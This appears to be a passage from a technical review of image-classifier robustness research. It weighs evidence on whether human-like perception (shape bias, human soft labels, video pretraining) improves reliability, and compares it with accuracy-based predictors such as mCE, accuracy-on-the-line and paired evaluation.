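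Training on stylised and ordinary photographs together avoided most of that loss. Accuracy on ordinary photographs was 74.6%, and the error score on ImageNet-C fell from 76.7 to 69.3, with improvements on 13 of the 15 corruptions. Geirhos and colleagues credited the shape-based representation, arguing that rain and noise easily disturb texture but leave an object's shape fairly stable.

Other differences between the two networks could also explain the result. The jointly trained network started from weights already trained on ImageNet and then went 45 times through a collection twice as large and far more varied, while the standard network had no second round of training. Gavrikov and Keuper's later figures suggest that shape bias alone is not enough. In their tests, the network trained only on stylised pictures was slightly less accurate on corrupted photographs than the standard one, although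 it kept a larger share of its ordinary accuracy (66% against 54%).

### Raising shape bias in other ways

Stylising is also a form of data augmentation, which adds altered copies of the training images so that the network sees more variety. In *Does enhanced shape bias improve neural network robustness to common corruptions?*, Mummadi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2021) separated the effect of this variety from that of shape bias by raising shape bias without stylised photographs.

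They trained small networks (ResNet-18) on 20 ImageNet classes. One training set consisted of edge maps, which are software-generated line drawings that keep an object's contours and discard its texture. Another contained edge maps with painting styles applied. A third contained equal blends of these stylised edge maps and the original photographs, which put the texture back. Every network also trained on ordinary photographs, and all reached about 87% accuracy on ordinary images, so differences in ordinary accuracy cannot explain their differences on corrupted images.

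The table gives the number of shape and texture answers on 100 cue conflict images, the resulting shape bias, and average accuracy on the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions.

| Training images added to photographs | Shape answers | Texture answers | Shape bias | Accuracy under corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 39 | 0.22 | 64.7 |
| Edge maps | 46 | 15 | 0.75 | 62.0 |
| Stylised photographs | 34 | 2 | 0.94 | 77.6 |
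| Stylised edge maps | 55 | 6 | 0.90 | 71.8 |
| Edge maps and stylised photographs | 62 | 5 | 0.93 | 71.6 |
| Stylised edge maps blended with photographs | 22 | 13 | 0.63 | 79.0 |

Training on edge maps greatly increased shape bias but slightly reduced accuracy under corruption, even though the edge-map network had trained for longer than the one trained only on photographs. Putting photographic texture back into the stylised edge maps reduced shape answers from 55 to 22 and raised accuracy by seven points, to the highest in the study.

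Mummadi and colleagues also stress that training on edge maps produces a stronger shape bias than training on stylised photographs. Edge maps did produce more shape answers (46 against 34), but the usual ratio was higher for stylised photographs (0.94 against 0.75) because the network trained on them hardly ever named the texture. The main conclusion holds on either measure. Accuracy under corruption has a correlation of −0.04 with the number of shape answers and 0.41 with the ratio, and six networks are too few to distinguish either correlation from zero.

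Variety of style explains the results better. Every training set with style transfer gave higher accuracy under corruption than the sets without it. Styles taken from other photographs of the same 20 classes worked nearly as well as styles taken from paintings. The two most robust networks were trained on images that kept photographic detail but varied widely in appearance.

Another experiment in the study suggests that such training changes how much weight a network gives to features it has already learned. The researchers took the network trained only on photographs and adjusted only the scaling and shifting values in its normalisation layers, which control how strongly each feature counts. Tuning these values on blurred images raised accuracy on blurred images from 43.0% to 77.3%, and tuning them on images with speckle noise raised accuracy on those from 61.3% to 82.7%. These gains show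 that the network had already learned features that survive blur and noise, but had given them little weight. The method is not a practical defence, because it requires knowing the corruption in advance.

Mummadi and colleagues conclude that the increase in shape bias is mostly a by-product of stylising. But they tested only synthetic corruptions, and shape bias may still help on pictures with no useful texture, such as sketches, where Gavrikov and Keuper found a moderate correlation.

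### Learning from people's disagreements

Standard training data give each image one correct label, even when the image is so unclear that people disagree about it. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues (2019), in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust*, instead trained networks on how people's answers were divided. They collected 511,400 labels from 2,571 people for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, about 51 per image, and named the dataset CIFAR-10H.

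The training minimises the cross-entropy between people's answers and the network's scores,

−Σ p_c log q_c,

where p_c is the share of people who chose class c and q_c is the network's score for it. If 60% of people call a tiny picture a cat and 40% call it a dog, the loss is lowest when the network's scores are 0.6 and 0.4. With the single label "cat", it is lowest when the score for "cat" is 1, which rewards the network for certainty that people do not have.

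Peterson and colleagues set up a good basic control by training eight network designs on the same 9,000 images twice, once with people's answers as the labels and once with the single correct labels. Training on people's answers raised average accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on other CIFAR-10 images, and from 49.4% to 51.4% on ImageNet-Far, a more distant test in which zebras count as horses and gazelles as deer. Accuracy improved for every network on every test set.

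Confidence improved more than accuracy. On ImageNet-Far, the cross-entropy with the correct labels fell from 2.9 to 1.8, so the geometric mean of the probability assigned to the correct label rose from about 6% to 17%. On images held back from training, the networks became much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right. This wider gap in confidence between right and wrong answers should make abstention more effective, although Peterson and colleagues did not test it.

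Any form of soft labelling, which spreads an image's label over several classes, might have a similar effect. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the networks on the 50,000 standard CIFAR-10 training images and then fine-tuned them with different kinds of label. One alternative, mixup, blends two images and their labels in the same proportion, without using human answers. Another gives every image in a class the same soft label, the average of people's answers for that class.

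The table shows results averaged over five of the eight networks (VGG, DenseNet, ResNeXt, PyramidNet and a variant of ResNet). The figures are cross-entropies, so lower is better. The last column comes from CIFAR-10.1, a set of newly collected images similar to those in CIFAR-10.

| Labels in fine-tuning | Distance from people's answers | Error on new images |
|---|---|---|
| Correct label only | 0.55 | 0.49 |
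| Mixup | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| People's average answers for the class | 0.40 | 0.42 |
| People's answers to each image | 0.32 | 0.41 |
| One label drawn at random from people's answers | 0.31 | 0.39 |

The networks that agreed more with people also did better on new images, which is consistent with agreement helping. But mixup alone produced about two thirds of the improvement from training on people's answers to each image, and the class averages produced nearly all of it. Using answers to individual images instead of class averages brought the networks much closer to people, from 0.40 to 0.32, but hardly changed the error on new images. Drawing a new label at random each time an image appeared did slightly better, perhaps because the added randomness helps by itself.

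Training on human labels also made predictions slightly worse on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, where average cross-entropy rose from 0.15 to 0.17. CIFAR-10.1 is only a mild shift, and the comparison with mixup did not include ImageNet-Far, so individual answers may help more on images that differ more from the training set.

The title's claim of robustness is weakest for adversarial images. Against a single-step attack, training on human labels raised accuracy in five of the eight networks, for example from 24% to 35% in Wide ResNet. A stronger, many-step attack reduced accuracy to 0% with ordinary labels and 1% with human labels, so the human labels offered no real protection against it, although the loss rose more slowly in the networks trained on them.

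### Matching judgements of similarity

Researchers can also change which images a network represents as similar. *Evaluating (and improving) the correspondence between deep neural networks and human representations* (2017) describes a simple version that leaves the network itself alone and learns one weight for each of its features. The similarity between images i and j becomes

s_ij = Σ w_k × f_ik × f_jk,

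where f_ik is the strength of feature k in image i. The procedure chooses the weights w_k so that the similarities come as close as possible to people's judgements. If people consider a bear and a dog similar because both are furry animals, features that the two share gain weight, and features that only reflect a green background lose it.

Closer agreement with people's judgements does not guarantee a more useful representation. Judgements about whether a bear is more like a dog or a truck contain little information about how to tell two dog breeds apart, so a transformation fitted only to such judgements may blur distinctions the network had already learned. *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) presents gLocal, a method that fits the broad arrangement of images to human judgements while preserving the network's own arrangement of close neighbours.

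The gLocal transformation increased agreement with human similarity judgements and improved few-shot learning and anomaly detection, the task of spotting images that do not belong with the rest. Anomaly detection matters for reliability because a classifier can abstain if it detects that an image, such as one of a wombat, shows none of the animals it was trained to recognise. But the benefit comes only partly from human judgements, since the method is designed to preserve structure that the network learned without them.

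A follow-up, *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), extends this approach to both fine and coarse similarities. It trains a teacher network to imitate human judgements, transfers the resulting structure to other networks, and reports better performance on out-of-distribution images. This is more direct evidence for a causal link. However, copying a capable teacher can help on its own, so crediting the human judgements with all of the gain would require comparing these networks with others that copied the same teacher before its training on human judgements.

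The benefit should also depend on the task. Human judgements favour distinctions that people notice, which suits everyday objects better than mammograms.

### Learning from video

People learn to see by watching objects move and turn, whereas most networks learn from separate photographs. Parthasarathy, Eslami and colleagues (2022), in *Self-supervised video pretraining yields human-aligned visual representations*, tested whether more human-like experience would help. Their method, VITO, trains a ResNet-50 to represent frames from the same 2.56-second clip similarly and frames from other videos differently. An added attention module learns which parts of a frame are most useful for this.

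They compared VITO with other ResNet-50 networks on video frames and on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that most networks get wrong. The "nearby frames" column shows accuracy when the test extends up to ten frames from the clearest view of the object. They measured error consistency on edge drawings and on cue-conflict, blurred and noisy images, taking the noise ceiling into account.

| Training | ImageNet-A (%) | Clearest frame (%) | Nearby frames (%) | Error consistency |
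|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs | 2.2 | 67.7 | 52.4 | 0.329 |
| Unlabelled photographs (MoCLR) | 3.7 | 64.7 | 50.0 | 0.335 |
| Stylised and ordinary photographs | 2.0 | 68.4 | 51.7 | 0.330 |
| Adversarial training | 2.1 | 65.2 | 51.6 | 0.389 |
| Video (VITO) | 5.4 | 70.6 | 57.2 | 0.422 |

VITO had the highest accuracy in every column and agreed most with people. It also lost less accuracy than the other networks on another set of corruptions, which imitate effects such as fog and poor focus in a three-dimensional scene. At the highest corruption strength, its advantage over the network trained on labelled photographs was about ten percentage points.

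Human-like experience is a doubtful explanation for this. Earlier networks trained on video did much worse than those trained on photographs. CycleCon, for example, scored 0.4% on ImageNet-A and 30.1% on nearby frames. Parthasarathy and colleagues also chose their videos in a way that has little to do with childhood. They searched for clips whose titles named one of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, then kept only those in which an ImageNet classifier recognised the right object, about 1.18 million of five million. This filter made the videos resemble the photographs in ImageNet.

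VITO therefore differs from MoCLR, its closest counterpart, in the source and selection of its images, its attention module and its cropping method. The researchers varied these parts separately, but mostly measured the effect on segmentation, the task of outlining objects, rather than on accuracy under shift. A cleaner test would train one copy of the model on the videos and another on the same frames treated as unrelated still images, with everything else unchanged.

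The other rows cover older methods. Adding stylised photographs raised the network's shape bias but left its error consistency with people almost unchanged. Adversarial training made the errors more like people's, but accuracy on ImageNet-A and on video frames stayed the same or fell slightly. Both methods reduced the loss of accuracy under the three-dimensional corruptions, but this benefit did not extend to the natural photographs and videos.

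Results from imitating an infant's eyesight would be similarly hard to interpret. A network could begin with blurred, pale images and receive sharper ones as training went on. Because blurring images is also a form of augmentation, the right control would be a network trained on the same images in random order.

### Attention maps and models of the brain

Another way to make a network more human-like is to train it to use the same parts of a picture that people use. For the ClickMe dataset, people clicked on the regions they found most informative for recognising an object. Other researchers used maps of such regions to train a "harmonised" ResNet-50, so that the regions that most influenced its answers matched the ones people found important.

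Parthasarathy and colleagues found that the harmonised network's maps scored 45.5 for agreement with people's maps, compared with 34.4 for a network with ordinary training. VITO, which was not trained on human maps, scored 47.7. The comparison is imperfect because VITO's maps come from its attention module, while the harmonised network's are calculated from how each pixel affects the output. The scores also measure only agreement between maps, so they provide no evidence that harmonising improves accuracy under shift.

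Agreement about regions can also differ from other measures of agreement. MoCLR's maps scored only 21.4, far below those of the network trained on labelled photographs, but the two models had almost the same error consistency. A useful control for attention training would be a map that highlights the middle of every picture, where photographers usually place the object.

Brain research has inspired changes to both training and network design. As Hoak and colleagues recount, one team used recordings of brain activity to guide a network's training and reported that the network became more robust. Another team built the VOne block, the V1-like first stage in VOneAlexNet, and reported that adding the block to a ResNet improved resistance to adversarial attacks and common corruptions without reducing ordinary accuracy.

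The doubts about the adversarial robustness of VOne networks come from *gradient masking*. The gradient shows which changes to an image would raise the loss. If part of a network makes the gradient uninformative, most attacks fail even though harmful changes still exist. Gradient masking does not affect the reported gain on corruptions, since fog and noise do not depend on a gradient. Crediting that gain to the block's resemblance to V1 would require comparing the block with other fixed filters that remove similar detail but are not based on the brain.

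### Mixing generative and discriminative training

Chang Ortega and colleagues changed agreement with people without using any human data in training. They varied only the balance between modelling what images look like (the generative term) and choosing the right class (the discriminative term):

objective = α × generative term + (1 − α) × discriminative term.

The researchers rescaled the generative term during training so that neither term would dominate the other. For each set of images, they trained 11 networks, one for each value of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and compared them with people in six ways.

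Agreement was always highest for a mixture, but the best mixture depended on the measure. The best α was about 0.3 for agreement with the ClickMe maps, 0.5 to 0.6 for most other measures and 0.8 for the uncertainty in CIFAR-10H. Shape bias rose steadily with α, while error consistency peaked in the middle, so beyond that point the networks chose shape more often but their errors became less human-like.

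The CIFAR-10H result is relevant to Peterson and colleagues' work because it shows that a network's uncertainty can become more human-like without any human soft labels. Chang Ortega and colleagues did not test whether this more human-like uncertainty helps a classifier abstain on unclear images.

They also raised shape bias after training. For networks with α of at least 0.3, they repeatedly adjusted each test image to make it more likely under the network. This weakened the image's texture, and the networks classified by shape more often. As with blurring at test time, the adjustment changed a measure of agreement with human perception without the network learning anything new.

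The more generative ImageNet networks took longer to train, so the amount of computation was not quite equal. More importantly, the study's main result concerns agreement with people. The mixtures that agreed most generalised well, but this does not show that they generalised well because of their greater agreement.

### Where the gains come from

Stylised training improves reliability mainly through data augmentation rather than by increasing shape bias. Shape bias could rise while accuracy on corrupted images fell, and the most robust network in the controlled comparison had only a moderate shape bias. VITO's gain is large but has several possible causes, including the careful selection of videos. Adversarial training made errors more human-like without improving accuracy on natural photographs or videos, which is evidence against a general causal link between human-likeness and reliability.

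The evidence is better for human soft labels, which beat single labels on the same images and, in the averages above, kept a small advantage over mixup. That advantage was in cross-entropy, which depends on confidence as well as accuracy, and using an average label for each of the ten classes gave most of it. For better accuracy in fog, the evidence favours more varied training images. Collecting many answers per image makes more sense when the aim is a classifier that is less confident about ambiguous images. It may not require relabelling everything, because Peterson and colleagues found that about 30% of their images accounted for most of the disagreement between people.

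## Do accuracy-based measures predict reliability better?

A buyer who wants to know how a classifier will cope with new kinds of image can look at its accuracy on ordinary test photographs, on deliberately corrupted ones, or on a labelled sample of the images it will be used on. Some methods estimate accuracy on new images without correct labels. Most of these measures need no answers from people, so measuring agreement with human perception is worth the extra effort only if it adds information that they lack.

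### Mean corruption error

ImageNet-C contains the ImageNet test photographs under 15 corruptions, each at five strengths. Its standard score is the mean corruption error (mCE). For each corruption c, researchers add up the classifier's error rates E at the five strengths and divide by the same sum for a baseline network, usually AlexNet, whose error rates are B:

CE_c = (E_c1 + … + E_c5) / (B_c1 + … + B_c5).

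The mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage:

mCE = 100 × (CE_1 + … + CE_15) / 15.

If a classifier gets 40% of foggy images wrong on average and AlexNet gets 80% wrong, the classifier's corruption error for fog is 0.5. Dividing by AlexNet's error keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average across corruptions, which is called the mean corruption error (mCE). Stylised training lowered this score on ImageNet-C.

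Mean corruption error (mCE) is easy to compute because software makes the corrupted pictures and each one keeps its original's label. It also keeps improving as a classifier becomes more accurate than people. Its main drawback is that it mixes overall accuracy with robustness to corruption. A classifier that makes fewer errors on both clean and corrupted images gets a lower mCE, even if corruption lowers its accuracy by as much as before.

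### Accuracy on the line

The cheapest forecast uses only accuracy on ordinary test images. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, trained and tested more than 3,000 models to see how well it works. They compared each model's accuracy on images like its training images with its accuracy on shifted ones. For many shifts, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line:

Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy) = a × Φ⁻¹(ordinary accuracy) + b.

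Φ⁻¹ is the probit function, the inverse of the normal cumulative distribution function. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so an improvement from 98% to 99% is larger on this scale than one from 50% to 51%.

ImageNetV2 is a new set of test photographs that researchers collected by closely following the original ImageNet procedure. In *Agreement-on-the-Line*, Baek, Jiang and colleagues (2022) fitted the line to 50 models on this set and found a = 0.946 and b = −0.309. The fitted line predicts that a model with 80% ordinary accuracy will reach about 69% on ImageNetV2, and one with 90% will reach about 82%.

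The table shows how much of the variance in OOD accuracy the line explained for some of the shifts that Miller and colleagues tested.

| Shift | Variance explained (%) |
|---|---|
| Newly collected images like those in CIFAR-10 | 99.7 |
| ImageNetV2 | 99.6 |
| Fog added to CIFAR-10 images | 99.0 |
| Satellite images from later years | 98.4 |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models pretrained on ImageNet | 88.1 |
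| Wildlife photographs from new cameras, models trained from scratch | 53.6 |
| Random noise added to CIFAR-10 images | 44 |

Training a network for longer or on more images of the same kind moved it along the line but not off it.

Ordinary accuracy failed most clearly as a predictor on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images in which the task is to spot tumours and the shifted images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50%, the same as guessing, to 95% at the new hospital, so ordinary accuracy would have given the hospital almost no help in choosing among them. Another measure could add the most in cases like this, but Miller and colleagues did not test whether agreement with people would have helped.

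The researchers found a partial explanation for the noise result. In a simplified mathematical model, the line appears when the shift preserves the pattern of variation in the images, even if it changes the overall amount. Ordinary random noise changes that pattern because it affects every pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together. When the researchers added noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs, the line explained 93% of the variance, compared with 44% for ordinary noise.

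### Effective robustness

Once we know the line, we can ask whether a model does better than its ordinary accuracy would lead us to expect. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, call the difference effective robustness:

ρ = OOD accuracy − β(ordinary accuracy),

where β is the OOD accuracy that the line predicts. They fit the line to standard models only, using a scale much like the probit. A model with 80% ordinary accuracy and 72% on ImageNetV2 would be about three percentage points above the line in the earlier example.

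Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models and found that most robustness techniques had little or no effect under natural shifts, which use unaltered images. Effective robustness to corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for adversarial attacks the correlation was −0.05. A good mCE is therefore weak evidence that a classifier will do better on new photographs than its ImageNet accuracy predicts.

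Training on much larger datasets helped in several cases, but not reliably. Noisy Student was 1.1 points above the line on ImageNetV2, while another network trained on the same 300 million images was 0.2 points below it. Noisy Student also fits poorly with the idea that human-like models are more robust, because its error consistency with people was no higher than AlexNet's.

A model can have high effective robustness but poor accuracy. On a test that scores a model by its worst answer among neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But the ResNet-50 versions were 8.5 points less accurate on this test than an ordinary ResNet-50, because adversarial training had greatly lowered their ordinary accuracy. Taori and colleagues therefore recommend also checking relative robustness, the OOD accuracy with a technique minus the OOD accuracy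 without it.

Comparing models with different training data creates a further problem. In *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*, Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) compared standard ImageNet networks with CLIP models trained on captioned web images. The CLIP models seemed unusually robust when ImageNet accuracy was the reference, but the ImageNet networks seemed more robust when the reference was accuracy on test images from one of the web collections. Each group looked better when the reference images were unlike its own training images, because its accuracy on them was low and the line therefore predicted low accuracy under shift.

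Shi and colleagues solved this by using both reference sets at once. If x and y are a model's accuracies on the two sets, the expected OOD accuracy comes from

logit(expected OOD accuracy) = w₁ × logit(x) + w₂ × logit(y) + b.

For CLIP models trained on 15 million LAION images, average effective robustness over four shifted test sets fell from 6.0 points to zero. The new formula also worked better on downloaded CLIP models not used to fit it. For those trained on LAION, the average prediction error fell from 22.6 to 2.6 points, although their accuracy on ImageNet-R was still 7.5 points above the prediction. The method requires knowing what each model was trained on, which many companies keep secret.

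CLIP models also tend to make more human-like errors, so if a study adjusts only for ImageNet accuracy, a benefit of the training data could look like a benefit of human-likeness.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

Fitting the accuracy line requires labelled images from the shifted set, as *Predicting the Performance of Foundation Models via Agreement-on-the-Line* (2024) points out. Baek and colleagues found a way around this that uses agreement between *models*, with no people involved. It works as follows:

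1. Measure each model's accuracy on ordinary labelled images.
2. For every pair of models, count how often the two give the same label, first on the ordinary images and then on unlabelled shifted ones.
3. Fit a line to these agreement rates on the probit scale.
4. Use the slope and intercept of that line to turn each model's ordinary accuracy into a forecast of its OOD accuracy.

The method works because, for neural networks, the agreement line nearly coincides with the accuracy line whenever the accuracy line fits well. On ImageNetV2, the agreement line had a slope of 0.972 and an intercept of −0.274. For a model with 80% ordinary accuracy, it predicts 71%, compared with 69% from the true accuracy line. Baek and colleagues do not know why the lines match, and the lines did not match for other kinds of classifier, such as random forests.

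A refined version of the method had an average error of 2.1 percentage points on ImageNetV2 and 1.3 on satellite images. The error rose to 5.5 points on the tissue images and 5.0 on the wildlife photographs. In both cases, users would have had a warning without labelling any shifted images, because the agreement rates did not fall close to a line either.

A newer test, *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025), gave less encouraging results. It compared ten methods of predicting OOD performance without labels, including this one, using 1,444 models and 29 shifted datasets. Most methods did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural shifts. The choice of models may explain part of the failure. For many of the natural shifts, the benchmark has only 30 models per setting, all based on two network designs, and similar models are harder to rank than varied ones.

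*A Survey on Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (2024) notes that neither line holds under every kind of shift, and *ALSA* (2025), which presents another label-free method, acknowledges that no such method can be reliable under arbitrary shifts. The same images and classifier answers are compatible with many sets of correct labels, so any forecast depends on an assumption about the shift.

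Labelling a small sample is often a better option. If a classifier's true accuracy on the new images is 70%, an estimate from 400 randomly chosen, correctly labelled images would be off by about 1.8 points on average. That is about as precise as the label-free forecasts on favourable shifts, and it works for any shift the buyer can sample, though not for conditions that nobody has photographed yet.

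### Does human agreement add anything once accuracy is known?

A partial correlation measures how closely two quantities are related after removing the linear effect of a third. If H is human agreement, R is reliability and A is accuracy, the partial correlation between agreement and reliability is

r_HR·A = (r_HR − r_HA × r_RA) / √((1 − r_HA²)(1 − r_RA²)).

Here is an invented example. Across a set of models, agreement has a correlation of 0.70 with reliability, accuracy has a correlation of 0.90 with reliability, and agreement and accuracy have a correlation of 0.75 with each other. Then

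r_HR·A = (0.70 − 0.75 × 0.90) / √(0.4375 × 0.19) = 0.025 / 0.288 ≈ 0.09.

In this example, accuracy accounts for almost all of the 0.70 correlation between agreement and reliability. Accuracy alone explains 81% of the variance in reliability, and adding agreement raises that by about 0.1 percentage points.

The result is also sensitive to small errors. The partial correlation would be 0.26 if the first correlation were 0.75 instead of 0.70, and −0.09 if it were 0.65. A partial correlation of 0.09 would need about 500 independent models to reach the usual threshold for statistical significance. The formula removes only the linear effect of accuracy, which is not enough for κ.

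Sucholutsky and Griffiths adjusted for ImageNet accuracy in this way and found that alignment still added a little information. Differences in training data may explain part of this, for the reason Shi and colleagues identified. Choksi and colleagues avoided much of that problem by comparing effective robustness only among ImageNet-trained models, and still found a link with similarity to brain scans. Both studies measured representational alignment, so they don't show whether error consistency adds anything. The VisAlign study did not adjust its strong correlation for accuracy.

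Hoak and colleagues compared the two kinds of measure directly, though only for weak adversarial attacks, and the accuracy-based benchmarks were the better predictor.

### Accuracy relative to people

Some measures combine accuracy with human data. Shen and colleagues designed theirs to address a weakness in ImageNet-C, which applies the same five settings of each corruption to every photograph. A setting that ruins one picture may hardly affect another. Brightening, for example, makes objects harder to see in a bright picture but easier to see in a dark one. Shen and colleagues therefore graded each corrupted picture by Δv, Hu and colleagues' 0-to-1 scale of lost visual information.

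If s(v) is a classifier's accuracy on pictures with damage v, its visually-continuous corruption robustness (VCR) is

VCR = ∫₀¹ s(v) dv,

which is its average accuracy when every degree of damage counts equally.

The change of scale can alter how models rank. ImageNet-C's images with Gaussian noise cover only 44% of the range of Δv, and hardly any have a Δv below 0.5. One of two networks trained on stylised photographs was more accurate on these images, but the other had the higher VCR.

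Shen and colleagues then compared each model's curve with people's, using two scores. The first, the Human-Relative Model Robustness Index (HMRI), measures how far the model falls short of people:

HMRI = 1 − (area by which people's curve is above the model's) / (area under people's curve).

The second, the Model Robustness Superiority Index (MRSI), measures how far the model exceeds them:

MRSI = (area by which the model's curve is above people's) / (area under the model's curve).

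Keeping the two separate shows where a model outperforms people on badly damaged pictures without hiding its failures on mildly damaged ones. Under Gaussian noise, for example, the three best of the 21 networks were more accurate than people when Δv was above 0.85, but none matched people over the whole range.

HMRI is best understood as an accuracy measure that uses people as the baseline, much as mCE uses AlexNet, so a high HMRI doesn't mean that a model makes human-like errors. On pictures with median blur, a standard ResNet-50 had a VCR of 0.53, compared with about 0.84 for people, which gives an HMRI of 0.64. After further training on corrupted versions of about 12,000 photographs, its VCR rose to 0.69 and its HMRI to 0.83. The model had become more accurate on blurred pictures, but the ones it got wrong might still have been quite different from the ones people got wrong.

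The human data are expensive to collect, and this study included about 120,000 answers, but researchers can reuse some of them. People's accuracy fell in much the same way under all four kinds of noise, so answers for one kind of noise can be used for the other kinds. The same is true of the five kinds of blur. Researchers can't safely reuse results for networks this way, because most networks scored higher on uniform noise than on Gaussian noise, although people performed about equally well on both.

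### Do image-quality scores track failures?

Image-quality metrics score how good a picture looks, and developers usually calibrate them on people's ratings. If these scores also tracked classifiers' failures, a user could flag risky pictures automatically, without new human answers or labels. Drenkow and Unberath (2025) tested this in *A Causal Framework for Aligning Image Quality Metrics and Deep Neural Network Robustness* and found that common metrics hardly work for this purpose.

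They begin with a causal diagram in which the image determines both the quality score and the classifier's answer, but neither affects the other. They argue that the score should predict whether the answer is correct only if the metric and the classifier depend on some of the same features of the image. This argument is weaker evidence than the experiments, because two effects of a common cause are often correlated. For example, fog could lower both the quality score and the classifier's accuracy, even if each depended on a different feature of the image.

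The researchers ran four metrics and three networks on ImageNet-C, and for each combination used the quality score to predict whether the network would label an individual picture correctly. They report the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a randomly chosen correctly labelled picture gets a higher predicted chance of success than a randomly chosen mislabelled one. Guessing gives 0.5, and the twelve results ranged from 0.48 to 0.60. Even after averaging over all the pictures with the same corruption and strength, the correlation between quality and accuracy was never stronger than 0.47. Drenkow and Unberath then designed a metric specifically for classification, which they report correlates more strongly with network performance.

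These results are evidence against using judgements of a picture's appearance as an easy substitute for measuring human recognition. They are weaker evidence about agreement with human perception, because a picture can look terrible and still be easy to recognise as a bear.

### What average accuracy hides

Accuracy can fall from 80% to 70% in very different ways. In *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) pair a classifier's answer for each original image with its answer for the altered version, which gives five possible outcomes. The numbers in this table are invented.

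| Outcome for 100 images | Classifier A | Classifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Right both times | 70 | 55 |
| Right, then wrong | 10 | 25 |
| Wrong, then right | 0 | 15 |
| Same wrong label both times | 15 | 3 |
| Two different wrong labels | 5 | 2 |

Both classifiers' accuracy falls from 80% to 70%, but B gets 25 images wrong that it used to get right. Most of these new errors don't show up in its average accuracy because B also gets other images right that it used to get wrong.

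Accuracy can also hide changes in confidence. If a system accepts only answers with a confidence of at least 0.8, and a correct answer drops from 0.9 to 0.6, accuracy stays the same but the system now abstains. Even separate lists of confidences for the original and altered images may not show what happened. Wei and colleagues give an example with two images of the same class. Before the change, both answers are correct, with confidences of 0.9 and 0.6. Afterwards, one answer is correct with a confidence of 0.6 and the other is wrong with a confidence of 0.8. The image that started at 0.9 could now be the correct one, in which case the system has lost a usable answer, or the wrong one, in which case an accepted correct answer has become an accepted error. Distinguishing these cases requires matching each original image to its altered version.

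Paired evaluation can also help find failures in advance. Wei and colleagues gave 44 classifiers 18 corrupted versions of each photograph and averaged the probability that each classifier assigned to the correct class. They then tested whether low averages predicted which photographs the classifiers would get wrong when a camera recaptured them from a screen or a print. The table shows the share of all failures under mild recapture conditions that came from the 20% of photographs with the lowest averages.

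| How they ranked the photographs | Screen (%) | Print (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Average over 18 corrupted versions | 67 | 45 |
| Average over 18 milder changes, such as geometric ones | 60 | 37 |
| Confidence on the original | 58 | 36 |

The predictive information was specific to each photograph. When the researchers gave each photograph the score of another from the same class, the AUC fell from about 0.85 to 0.55 for screens and from about 0.80 to 0.58 for prints. Even with the original scores, the ranking was hardly better than chance under the most extreme print conditions.

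Corruption tests were thus fairly good at identifying the images a given classifier would get wrong, but Taori and colleagues found them poor at identifying the models that would do better than expected on natural photographs. A buyer choosing a model and an engineer looking for its weak points may therefore need different tests. When Wei and colleagues used summaries of the paired results to predict the performance of whole models, how much the summaries helped depended on what was being predicted and which simpler measure they were compared with.

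### Cost and coverage

The table compares these measures with error consistency. The second column refers only to the altered or shifted images, because every measure except mean corruption error and error consistency also uses labelled ordinary images.

| Measure | Labels for shifted images | Answers from people | When a model outperforms people | Calibration and abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
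| Mean corruption error | Copied from the originals | None | Keeps improving | Not covered |
| Ordinary accuracy and a known line | None for a new model | None | Keeps improving | Not covered |
| Effective robustness | Needed | None | Still works | Not covered |
| Agreement between models | None | None | Still works | Not covered |
| VCR with human comparison | Copied from the originals | Many, partly reusable | Counts the lead separately | Not covered |
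| Paired evaluation | Copied from the originals | None | Still works | Covers changes in confidence and acceptance |
| Error consistency (κ) | Needed | Needed for the same images | Must eventually fall | Not covered |

Some models already outperform people on LAION-C, so behaviour above human accuracy is already a practical concern. The gap in the last column is just as important for safety. A classifier could have an excellent mCE and lie well above the accuracy line but still give wrong answers with high confidence. Of these measures, only paired evaluation would reveal this.

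Error consistency has the most demanding requirements in the table. To calculate κ, researchers need to know whether each answer is correct, so they need labels for the images as well as people's answers. With those labels and the classifier's confidence scores, they can calculate its accuracy, calibration error and accuracy at any chosen coverage on the same images. Human agreement can therefore be a useful predictor only for other images that nobody has labelled yet, including future ones.
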